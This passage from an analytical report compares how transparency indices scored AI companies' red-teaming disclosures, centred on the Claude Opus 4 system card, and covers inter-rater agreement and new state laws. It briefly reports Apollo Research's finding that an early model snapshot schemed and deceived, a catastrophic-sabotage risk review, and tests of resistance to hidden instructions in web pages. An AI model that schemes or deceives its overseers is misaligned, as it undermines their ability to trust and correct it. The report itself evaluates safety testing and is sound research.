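The scores therefore show how one well-informed critic saw seven companies in 2025, and they can't be used to rank the same companies now. His standards are still useful, because a reader can check a new system card for the threshold, the number of attempts, the tools and the reasoning that connects the results to the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), published by other researchers a month after he stopped, continues part of this work by comparing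 companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM.

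## What do the indices make of the same red-team report?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with a joint system card of more than 120 pages. Stanford's index and the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index both scored the testing it described, and Zach Stein-Perlman criticised some of the card's reasoning. SaferAI doesn't read system cards, but it scored the safety framework that Anthropic adopted the same month.

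Stanford awarded three of its five Risks points, the institute's panel gave a C+ for Risk Assessment, and SaferAI gave 34% overall, with 0% for open-ended red teaming. The C+ was the highest Risk Assessment grade among the seven companies.

### What Anthropic disclosed

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote up its findings. A second internal group then criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and another senior officer decided what safeguards each model needed. The testers used several snapshots from different points in training, including helpful-only ones, and the decision-makers saw the highest score from any snapshot.

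Much of the red teaming concerned biological weapons. Deloitte staff with "extensive biosecurity experience" spent three days questioning the standard and helpful-only versions of Opus 4. They found that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. A single expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days examining whether the model could help specialists invent new threats, and concluded that it was unlikely to help them to a worrying degree.

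Anthropic also ran a human uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but the company considered it too close to that threshold to rule out danger.

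Apollo Research tested an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. It advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally" because it found that the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful. Anthropic attributed the scheming largely to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which Anthropic later reduced. It believed the final model behaved much like its other released models, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that model.

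The card includes no results from the government testers, although the American and British institutes examined weapons, hacking and autonomy risks before release.

Anthropic reported that it elicited the model's capabilities by giving it specialised tools and refining the prompts after failures. In the hacking tests, it allowed 30 attempts per challenge. It also reported some results with and without safeguards. For example, the model's score for resisting hidden instructions in web pages and other material rose from 71% to 89% when Anthropic turned on its safeguards.

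The company disclosed several gaps. It ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear evaluations of its own, skipped one of the 40 Cybench hacking challenges for lack of time and infrastructure, and withheld some sensitive weapons results. It released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards and security measures, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

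### The verdicts side by side

The table compares these disclosures with the published decisions and lists the item behind each decision. For the AI Safety Index, "credited" means that staff entered the fact as evidence under an indicator, because the panel gave only one grade for all six indicators. For some rows, the last column gives SaferAI's score for the closest promise in Anthropic's framework.

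| Fact | What Anthropic disclosed | Stanford index | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of outside testers | Deloitte, Apollo Research, government bodies and others | Credited (external risk evaluation) | Credited in part (external safety testing) | 50% (outside replication of capability tests) |
| Testers' terms, pay and right to publish | Almost nothing | Asked for, not credited (pre-deployment risk evaluation) | Asked for, not credited (external safety testing) | 0% (non-interference) |
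| Number and expertise of red teamers | Deloitte's experts, without a number; one other expert | Number asked for, credited without one (external risk evaluation); expertise not asked for | Qualifications asked for, not credited (external safety testing) | 0% (open-ended red teaming) |
| Time | Three days and two days | Not asked for | Asked for, not credited (external safety testing) | 0% (open-ended red teaming) |
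| Model version | Early, helpful-only and standard versions | Not asked for | Credited (elicitation; external safety testing) | – |
| Scope of outside tests | Subjects listed for each group | Not asked for | Credited (external safety testing) | – |
| Tools and attempts | Tools described; 30 attempts in hacking | Asked for only as code, not credited (external reproducibility) | Credited (elicitation) | 75% (elicitation) |
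| Results in numbers | Dozens | Credited (risks evaluation) | Credited (dangerous-capability evaluations) | – |
| Human uplift trial | Method and result | Credited (risks evaluation) | Credited (human uplift trials) | – |
| Results before and after safeguards | For several risks | Credited (mitigations efficacy) | Not asked for | 50% (stated standard for safeguards) |
| Bounty for jailbreaks | New programme mentioned | Asked for, not credited (AI bug bounty) | Credited (bug bounties) | – |
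| Outside review of the company's own tests | None | Not asked for | Asked for, not credited (independent review) | – |
| What Anthropic did not test | Several gaps | Not asked for | Not asked for | – |

The two indices that used the card agree on only a few rows. Both gave credit for the names of testers, the numerical results and the uplift trial, and called for terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

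### Different questions

Stanford CRFM and the Future of Life Institute classified Deloitte's work for Anthropic differently because their criteria differ. Stanford CRFM counted the firm among the parties that Anthropic had contracted to evaluate risks, and its rule doesn't require such parties to be independent. The Future of Life Institute listed Deloitte's red teaming with Anthropic's internal tests. Its indicator on outside testing excludes collaborative arrangements, and Deloitte had also written a set of weapons questions for Anthropic, helped build its virology tasks and graded the uplift trial. This work gives Deloitte useful knowledge of the model, but the firm isn't an outsider in the way that a government institute is.

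The institute's indicator on outside testing covers how long testers had. For OpenAI's o3, the sheet records that METR had 15 days, but it gives no duration for any of Anthropic's testers. The card gives three days for Deloitte, but the sheet omits this because staff had put Deloitte under another heading.

The two indices also treat safeguards differently. Stanford CRFM awarded its mitigations point for results before and after Anthropic applied its defences. The institute asks whether a company tested a model without safeguards, and its reviewers praised Anthropic and OpenAI for using helpful-only versions. None of the institute's six Risk Assessment indicators covers the comparison of results before and after defences.

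But using a helpful-only model doesn't guarantee the strongest test. On one virology task, Anthropic found that the final safety-trained models did better than the helpful-only variants, the opposite of what a reader would have expected from knowing only that the company had used a helpful-only model.

SaferAI's 0% for open-ended red teaming is even further removed from the report's findings, because it measures whether Anthropic's framework includes a commitment to a dedicated process for finding unknown risks. Anthropic's testers did find a serious problem that they were not mainly looking for. Early versions of Opus 4 would help plan terrorist attacks if instructed to. While investigating, the company discovered that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and restored it. SaferAI could not give credit for this because Anthropic had reported the work without committing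 to do it again.

### Different thresholds

The difference between the indices' thresholds is clearest for Anthropic's bug bounty, which offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The Future of Life Institute wanted to know whether the company paid people to attack its model, so it accepted the programme as evidence after recording its subject, maximum reward and start date. Stanford withheld its point because outsiders couldn't read the full rules.

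Stanford CRFM was as lenient with Anthropic as with OpenAI about the number of testers. It gave Anthropic the point on contracted evaluators based on a list of organisations, even though the evidence doesn't show how many people Deloitte assigned to the work.

Stanford's scorers checked whether Anthropic had published figures for risk results, not what the figures were. For example, the entry lists hacking scores from Opus 4 alongside a web-hacking score of 11 out of 15, which was Sonnet 4's. Opus 4 had solved 12 of those challenges, but the error did not affect the point awarded.

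The institute's reviewers did consider whether the results were reassuring. In the July 2025 edition, a C meant "moderate confidence with concerning gaps" that a company's tests would detect dangerous capabilities, and a D meant low confidence. One panellist who gave Anthropic her highest score still wrote that she had "very low confidence" in timely detection, partly because companies invested so little in outside evaluations. Taken literally, that comment corresponds to a D or worse. The panel's average of 2.5 for Anthropic therefore probably includes some credit for being ahead of its competitors, although the Future of Life Institute intended the scale to be absolute.

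### Different evidence

Some facts were missing because Anthropic did not return the institute's 2025 survey, which asked about testers' access, time, pay and publication rights. OpenAI returned it, so its entry in the sheet covers all four. Anthropic also didn't write its own report for Stanford, according to Stanford CRFM's list (2025). Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A paragraph from Anthropic on its contracts might have earned it the pre-deployment point.

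Other evidence came out too late for the institute, which stopped collecting on 24 June 2025. Three weeks later, Anthropic published *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which named the security firm Pattern Labs as its partner in the hacking tests and described the tests in more detail.

A more important addition came at the end of October, when Anthropic (2025) finished a pilot report on the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4, which it published with a review by METR. Anthropic largely agreed with METR and its own internal reviewers, though it did not endorse every concern. The institute had correctly entered "None" under independent review, and METR's review comes close to what it was looking for, because an outside group checked the company's reasoning as well as its model. But METR reviewed a later report on a single kind of risk, five months after the model's release,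 not the tests in the original card.

### Whether the results support the conclusion

Stein-Perlman's verdict doesn't fit in the table because he judged the argument rather than a list of facts. His first examples, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, came from the Claude 3.7 card, but he discussed the Claude 4 card in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. There he quoted Anthropic's rationale for a set of challenges in which a model attacks insecure software. Anthropic argued that the challenges were good for ruling out danger because a model without these skills probably couldn't carry out operations alone or help experts much.

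This kind of test is reassuring only if the model fails it. Opus 4 solved five of the nine challenges, including four of the five easy ones. Anthropic concluded that the model did not have catastrophically risky hacking abilities, but its policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so readers can't tell what score would have led the company to a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about OpenAI's o3.

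The complaint applies less to the weapons tests, many of which had a threshold. For instance, Anthropic would have been concerned if Opus 4 had beaten human experts on at least 27 of Deloitte's 33 questions, and it beat them on 17. Anthropic also did not claim that the model was safe without the stricter safeguards.

A Future of Life Institute reviewer made nearly the same criticism as Stein-Perlman, writing that reasoning to link a test to a risk was "usually absent". The institute then advised Anthropic to include such reasoning in its cards. None of Stanford's Risks indicators requires it. Stanford did give Anthropic a point for disclosing risk thresholds, but a company can earn that point without explaining how a particular result relates to its thresholds.

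### Facts that earned nothing

Only Stanford gives credit for disclosing attack results before and after safeguards. Anthropic received no credit from any of the instruments for disclosing how many hours red teamers spent, or for four other disclosures that a careful reader would want.

The most striking part of the report is Apollo's advice not to deploy the early snapshot. Stanford CRFM quoted Anthropic's sentence about hiring Apollo, but none of Apollo's findings. The institute's sheet on outside testing describes the material as a "one-page summary, results worded by Apollo", without repeating the advice. Panellists could follow the link to the card, but a company that published a very favourable page from Apollo would have received the same entry.

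The second is that Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. The institute did record that Apollo had used an early snapshot. Neither the institute nor Stanford has an indicator for whether anyone repeated a worrying test after the company fixed the problem.

The indices also gave no credit for disclosing the uncertainty in the uplift trial. The groups were small, and both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio between them would have been about 2.9, above the level Anthropic considered acceptable. The institute's sheet gives the group sizes but not their scores, and Stanford's entry cites only the chart's title.

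Finally, no instrument gave Anthropic credit for admitting what it had not tested. In the institute's sheet, the row for biological and chemical risks says "Yes" for Anthropic and lists more than ten evaluations, but all the tests it names are biological. Stanford CRFM quoted Anthropic's admission about chemical tests only as a gap in the company's evidence on safeguards. Under a stricter reading, Anthropic could have lost the mitigations point because of that admission, a risk that a company could avoid by not mentioning chemical weapons.

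These omissions matter most for the strongest claim in the card. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 fell well short of the next danger level, ASL-4, at which a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It had three kinds of biological evidence. The first was a set of creative biology questions with no clear pass mark, which Anthropic considered weak evidence. The second was a set of six computational tasks, and the models scored clearly below the threshold on four of them. The third was the opinion of one expert after two days with the model. Readers need to know that there was only one expert, who had only two days, to decide how far to trust the claim, but Anthropic would have scored the same on all three instruments if it had left out both facts.

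## Has disclosure of red teaming declined?

The Stanford index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The index team announced the latest result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Nearly two-thirds of the fall came from the team scoring a different set of companies, and few of the losses the article describes concern red teaming. Changes in red-teaming disclosure have been mixed. Meta disclosed much less about its 2025 flagship model than about its predecessor, then much more about its 2026 flagship. Anthropic went from naming six outside testers to naming one.

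### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 indices

The team kept nine of its 100 indicators unchanged, added 55 and adapted the rest, often making the rules stricter. Stanford HAI briefly acknowledges the new criteria before giving the two averages.

Some of the changes made points easier to earn. For the first time, the team gave companies an example answer for every indicator, and Wan and colleagues found that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples. The team also began awarding points to companies that lacked a piece of information but named the supplier that held it. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, so the overall effect of the new rules is unknown.

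The selection of companies changed too. In 2024 the team asked 19 developers for a report and scored only the 14 that sent one. xAI was among the five that didn't, so it had no effect on the average. In 2025 only seven companies wrote reports, and the team scored six others from public documents, including xAI, whose 14 points lowered the average.

### The same nine companies in both years

Nine companies have scores from both years. Wan and colleagues report most of these scores directly. AI21 Labs' 2024 score of 75 is its 2023 score of 25 plus the 50-point rise reported in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

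| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
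| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

These nine companies' scores fell by 6.1 points on average, while the average for the whole index fell by 17.2, from 57.9 to 40.7. The other 11.1 points come from changes in which companies the index included. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies tend to score higher when they write their own. Their scores fell by a combined 42 points, out of a net loss of 55 for all nine companies. Mistral's score would probably have fallen anyway, because its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not.

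The seven companies that wrote reports in both years had an average transparency score of 56.0 in 2024 and 54.1 in 2025. The average changed little because IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, which offset most of the 60 points that the other five lost.

The drop in participation is itself a decline. Microsoft and Stability AI both wrote reports in 2024, but in 2025 Microsoft declined to write one and Stability AI didn't answer the team's request. Of the companies that didn't participate that year, one told the team that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

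The 2024 average was also an unusually high starting point. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and the new facts they disclosed added 14.2 points to the average, about two-thirds of that year's rise. AI21 Labs gained its 50 points entirely by disclosing more about the same flagship model.

Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score went from 36 to 54 to 43. They still scored higher in 2025 than in 2023, but the comparison overstates the gain. In 2023, eight companies contested their scores, and their objections raised those scores by 1.25 points on average, according to Stanford CRFM. In 2025, much longer exchanges with companies added almost ten points.

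### The Risks indicators alone

The total score covers topics from training data to water use, so the Risks subdomain is a better guide to red teaming. The subdomain had seven indicators in 2023 and 2024 and has five now. The team rewrote, merged or added all five, so none of the nine unchanged indicators concerns risk testing.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
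| Amazon | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Anthropic | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Google | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| Meta | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| OpenAI | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| All six | 14 of 42 (33%) | 25 of 42 (60%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The counts for 2024 combine the 2023 scores from Stanford CRFM with the changes in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Between 2024 and 2025, three of the six companies stayed almost level. AI21 Labs and OpenAI each rose from 57% to 60%, and Amazon fell from 43% to 40%. The drop in the combined figure comes from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

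The new rules can explain Anthropic's fall, since the two points it missed were for reproducible tests and for its outside testers' terms. OpenAI missed the same two points. The old indicator on outside testing did not require companies to disclose these terms. If the team had credited both companies for naming their testers, the six companies' share would have been 50%.

Google's and Meta's lost points are harder to attribute to the wording. Neither earned the point for contracted evaluators, even though the scorers awarded it leniently to other developers. Both also missed the point for publishing test results. Google may have missed it because the rule requires results at the time of release, and Google was slow to publish its documents on Gemini 2.5.

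Counting the companies that published results from their own risk tests gives another comparison between the editions. In 2024, five of 14 developers (36%) had evaluated unintentional harm, such as bias, and four (29%) had evaluated intentional harm, such as disinformation. In 2025, four of 13 (31%) published evaluations covering most of the risks on their own lists. The definitions differ, but the figures show no sign of a collapse in published risk testing.

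The share of developers that described their risks at all fell from 12 of 14 to nine of 13 in 2025. The four that did not were Mistral and three developers new to the index: Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI.

### Disclosures that companies dropped

Most of the declines in disclosure that Wan and colleagues document do not involve red teaming. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider, and Meta stopped giving the number of chips it had used. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card explained how reviewers and automated systems caught people misusing the model, and the o3 card covered this in much less detail. That change is closer to red teaming, but it concerns monitoring after release.

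Meta is the clearest case of a company disclosing less about risk. In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta divided the risks it considered into three groups: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4, for which Meta published no technical report. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost more points in the part of the index that covers models, including their risks and safeguards, than in any other part.

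Stanford HAI describes Google's model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 as significantly delayed, and British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments to release such documents. Researchers can still learn from a late report, but people who use the model at launch have to do so without it.

xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 with no model card. It published a card for Grok 4.1 that November, so this particular gap lasted only a few months. The company then failed to return the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, after returning it for every earlier edition.

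### Outside testers named in 2025 and 2026

The names of outside testers are one of the few red-team disclosures that can be compared between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 column below comes from the Stanford index, and the 2026 column comes from the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets.

| Company | 2025 model | Testers named | 2026 model | Testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 |
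| OpenAI | o3 | 5 | GPT-5.5 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | None credited | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | None credited | Muse Spark | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | None credited | Grok 4.1 | None |
| Total | | 11 | | 17 |

The total number of testers rose by six because of increases at Google and Meta. OpenAI's five for GPT-5.5 leave out Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which the Future of Life Institute's sheet on outside testing doesn't name. Some of the increase may reflect the different sources, since the 2026 figures include companies' answers to a survey that asked directly about outside testing, and the two indices count testers differently. Anthropic's six in 2025 included Deloitte, which the institute treated as part of Anthropic's internal testing, and Eleos AI Research, which studied the model's possible welfare. Without those two, Anthropic's count still fell from four to one.

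Meta's recovery is too large to be explained by how disclosures are counted. The institute's evidence on Muse Spark comes from a safety report that covers weapons, hacking and loss of control from page 15 to page 70. Meta reported how many attempts it allowed, which tools it supplied, and the results with and without safeguards.

Anthropic meanwhile disclosed more about some of its own red teaming, an improvement that counting names alone would not show. For Opus 4.7, it gave the number of experts who had probed the model for help with known weapons. It had not given this number for Deloitte's similar work in 2025.

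### The AI Safety Index's grades

The AI Safety Index has had four editions. The first, in December 2024, had 42 indicators. The Risk Assessment domain has had the same six indicators since at least July 2025, so the grades are easiest to compare from then on.

In July 2025 Anthropic received a C+ for Risk Assessment, the highest grade given. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a B that December and a C+ in July 2026. Taken at face value, the grades show the two companies' testing improving for six months and then getting worse.

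The drop could be quite small. The Future of Life Institute appears to round its averages down, since it shows Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 as a C+ although a B- is worth 2.7. If it rounds domain averages the same way, a B covers averages from 3.0 up to 3.3 and a C+ covers 2.3 up to 2.7, so a fall of just over 0.3 could take a company from a B to a C+. If three reviewers graded the domain, one of them could cause that fall by lowering their grade by a full letter.

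The panel stayed largely the same between the last two editions, but Robert Trager joined it. The institute doesn't disclose who graded which domain, so his grades might have changed the Risk Assessment average, or he might not have graded that domain.

Each edition covered different models. Anthropic's July 2025 grade covered Claude Opus 4, and its July 2026 grade covered Opus 4.7. The scale also considers how well a company controls serious harm, so as its models become more capable, a company can run the same tests, publish the same details and still receive a lower grade.

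The institute also reworded the scale. In July 2025, a C meant moderate confidence that a company's tests would detect dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, it meant partial assessments with little external input and serious harms "mostly controlled". Anthropic's two C+ grades, a year apart, therefore don't mean quite the same thing. The institute doesn't explain in its commentary on the domain why either company fell from a B.

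The overall grades are also a poor measure of disclosure. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, four fell, three stayed level and Meta rose. But the institute had added indicators on real-world safety incidents and military use, which count towards the overall grade. OpenAI, for example, fell from a C+ to a C overall, even though the institute credited it with leading on risk assessment in the same edition.

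### Fewer human uplift trials

The leading companies now report human uplift trials less often for their flagship models. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and two for Opus 4.6, but none for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute also found trials only for earlier models at OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic changed its testing and disclosed the change. The Opus 4.7 system card describes uplift trials as part of the company's general process, then explains that for this model Anthropic relied instead on red teaming, long tasks and automated tests of knowledge. OpenAI's and Google's documents don't mention an uplift trial for their newer models, so an outsider can't tell whether the companies stopped running the trials or stopped reporting them.

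Anthropic may have had less to learn from another trial. It had already concluded that Opus 4.7 needed safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, the stricter set it had introduced with Opus 4, and it was unlikely to remove them because of a trial's results. A trial could still have shown how much harm someone might do after getting past the safeguards. One of the institute's reviewers called the lack of trials "a big threat vector."

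Trials with people also take time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated and helped pay for Panoplia Laboratories' trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google later cited the results in its safety report on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. If companies keep releasing models every few months, published trials will often cover an older model, and an index that scores only each company's current flagship will give those trials little or no credit.

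The institute scored Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's flagship, so its finding would not cover any uplift trial that Anthropic ran on its more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Some coverage of the July 2026 edition focused on companies retreating from their safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped commitments to unilaterally stop work if a model comes too close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised such a pause but now promises to consider one, depending on what its competitors do.

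These changes affect what a company will do after a bad test result. They don't reduce what it publishes about the test, and a company can disclose more while weakening its commitments. Anthropic's current framework has a weaker pause commitment than the previous one, but it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Meta also weakened its pledge in the period when it began to publish much more about its testing.

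A disclosure is more useful when the company has pledged to stop at a certain threshold, because readers can compare a published result with the threshold and know what should follow. Without that pledge, they may have no idea what the company will do about the result.

### What the new state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps the developer took under its safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes a matching duty from 1 January 2027, so it should add little for companies that already comply in California.

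The clause on evaluators does not require the developer to name them or to disclose their access, time, payment or right to publish. It also does not require outside testing, so a developer could presumably comply by reporting that no third party took part.

The deadline is a bigger change. SB 53 requires a company to summarise its risk assessments by the time it releases a covered model. Google released Gemini 2.5 weeks before publishing such a summary, and xAI released Grok 4 without any report. Both releases would have broken the law if it had applied in 2025 and covered those models.

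It is harder to tell whether the law has changed what companies publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released the models in the institute's July 2026 edition after SB 53 took effect, and all four described outside testing. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, predates the law and specifies no outside testing. One would expect this difference if the law had increased disclosure.

But three of those four companies had started earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI were naming outside testers in the first half of 2025. Google described third-party testing in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. Only Meta's change coincides with the law. Meta had also reshuffled its leadership, and the institute's reviewers then noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI. Its new report contains far more than SB 53 requires, so a wish to comply can't fully explain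 the change.

European rules may have had more influence on which risks companies report. Wan and colleagues judged that the EU's Code of Practice came too late to affect their 2025 scores, but they noticed that Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk the code singles out, to its safety framework. Google then reported manipulation tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the institute's sheets list none for OpenAI or Meta.

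No edition of the Stanford index yet covers models released under SB 53. The 2025 scores, based on flagship models from May 2025, can serve as a baseline for the next edition. Disclosure could still decline even if developers fully comply with the law. For example, Anthropic could go from six named testers to one or none and still meet the requirement on third-party evaluators, as long as it said so.

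## Would other scorers reach the same scores?

On the Stanford index, a second scorer working from the same evidence would probably give the same score on most items. In 2025, two members of the index team independently scored every company on every indicator, and Wan and colleagues report that their scores matched 89.4% of the time. Outsiders can't check agreement on the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives only the panel's average grades. AI Lab Watch had a single scorer, so agreement between scorers couldn't be measured.

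### Agreement and chance

Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which people who score separately reach the same result. The Stanford scorers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 items in 2025, so their agreement rate was 89.4%, up from 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. The improvement may be due to the stricter definitions of 2025 and to the example answers, which led companies to write more uniform disclosures.

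The raw percentage of items on which two scorers agree overstates their consistency, because they will agree on some items by luck. Chance agreement is more common when points are rare. Midjourney and xAI, for example, each earned 14 points out of 100. Wan and colleagues point out that the two companies must have the same result on at least 72 indicators, because even if they had no points in common, both would have a zero on the remaining 72. Two scorers who each handed out 14 points at random would agree on about 76 indicators.

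Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the scorers would match if each awarded their usual share of points but placed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The values below are estimates, because Wan and colleagues publish neither a kappa nor the scorers' separate totals. Suppose that both scorers awarded 40.7% of the points, which is the average final score:

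1. Both would award the same point by chance 0.407 × 0.407 = 17% of the time.
2. Both would withhold it by chance 0.593 × 0.593 = 35% of the time.
3. Expected agreement is therefore about 0.52.
4. Kappa is (0.894 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.78.

But the scorers did this work before the companies replied, and the replies added 9.7 points to the average score. The scorers had therefore awarded closer to 31% of the points. At that rate, the agreement expected by chance rises to about 0.57 and kappa falls to about 0.75.

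The missing totals have little effect on kappa. Even if one scorer had been more generous in all 138 disagreements, the two would have awarded roughly 26% and 36% of the points, and kappa would change by less than 0.01. Using the final averages for 2023 and 2024, the same method gives a kappa of about 0.68 for 2023 and 0.70 for 2024, so the improvement in 2025 wasn't just because points became rarer.

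A common rule of thumb counts 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement. For yes-or-no judgements about long and vague corporate documents, 0.75 is a good result. However, both scorers belonged to the team that runs the index, so they probably shared an understanding of what each rule meant. An outsider with only the written rules might agree with them less often. For example, an outsider could easily have withheld IBM's point for the efficacy of its safeguards, since IBM reported no results from before and after it applied them.

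### How much one item matters

The agreement rate covers all 100 indicators, and Wan and colleagues don't give a separate rate for the five in the Risks subdomain. If the scorers disagreed on those five as often as on the rest, they initially disagreed on about seven of the 65 Risks items, and each company would have had a 43% chance of at least one disputed item among its five.

Reversing one scoring decision would change a company's total by one point out of 100 but its Risks score by 20 percentage points.

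Other scorers could easily have given OpenAI something other than 60% for Risks. The scorers were lenient about OpenAI's count of contracted testers but strict about the terms of its outside testing. OpenAI would have scored 40%, level with Amazon and Writer, if they had been strict about both, and 80%, second only to IBM, if they had been lenient about both. The written rule supports the strict decision on terms, but a different team could have enforced it less firmly.

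Total scores are steadier than scores on individual items. The scorers disagreed on about 11 items per company. If those disagreements were equally likely to go in either direction, the two scorers' totals for a company would typically differ by about three points. That is more than the gap between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39, so the order of those two means little, but it is far less than IBM's 60-point lead over OpenAI.

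### Would another team find the same evidence?

The two scorers read the same report on each company, so their agreement doesn't show whether another team would have found the same facts. The Stanford team did test this for the six companies that hadn't written their own reports, by comparing its search with an AI agent's.

The agent could run up to ten web searches for each indicator and read the full text of any PDFs it found. Like the human searchers, it used only the companies' own publications. For each indicator, team members then marked whether the people or the agent had found more relevant information, or whether both had found about the same. The table shows the average number of indicators per company on which one search did better.

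| Part of the index | Indicators | People found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model and its release, including Risks | 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use of the model | 36 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Whole index | 100 | 8 | 13 |

The two searches therefore differed on 21 indicators per company, about twice as many as the scorers disagreed on. The comparison is loose, because an extra fact doesn't always change a score. Still, it suggests that if someone repeated the index, differences in what the searchers found would affect the scores more than differences in how the scorers judged it.

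The agent found more than the people at five of the six companies and tied with them at Alibaba. It did best on facts scattered over many web pages. The people did better on the resources used to build a model. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the need to read a few documents closely. At Anthropic, people found more on five indicators about the model and its release, and the agent found more on two. Reports of red teaming also tend to be in long documents, but there is no breakdown for the Risks indicators alone.

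These figures don't mean that the agent could replace the team. It often returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and Wan and colleagues found that it took expertise to tell the difference. The people who compared the agent's search with the team's also came from that team. The agent gave each indicator a provisional score of 0 or 1, so a kappa between agent and humans could have been calculated, but the published comparison covers only the evidence.

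The companies' replies also changed the evidence. After seeing its first scores, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Most score changes came from these replies. A few came from the team applying its criteria more consistently across companies, so some first scores must have been inconsistent. A team that repeated the work without contacting the companies would probably get an average nearer 31 than 41, even if its scorers interpreted every rule the same way.

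### Why nobody can check the AI Safety Index's panel

All the panellists who grade a domain of the AI Safety Index receive the same evidence, so differences between their grades would come mainly from judgement. Outsiders can't measure how closely the panellists agree, because the Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages of their grades.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. A company's domain score is 3.0 whether three reviewers all give it a B or give it an A, a B and a C. Another reviewer would probably also give a B in the first case, but their grade would be hard to guess in the second.

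Even if the grades were released, agreement among reviewers would be hard to interpret. Reviewers weight the indicators as they see fit, so a low agreement rate might reflect different priorities rather than careless reading. Reviewers also don't grade every domain, so Risk Assessment may have only a few grades, which would make any agreement statistic imprecise.

The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts use their discretion and keeping them consistent. In the Governance and Accountability domain, for example, reviewers treated missing evidence differently. According to the institute's summary, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The same could happen in Risk Assessment, where those three companies and Alibaba disclosed almost nothing, although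 all four received an F.

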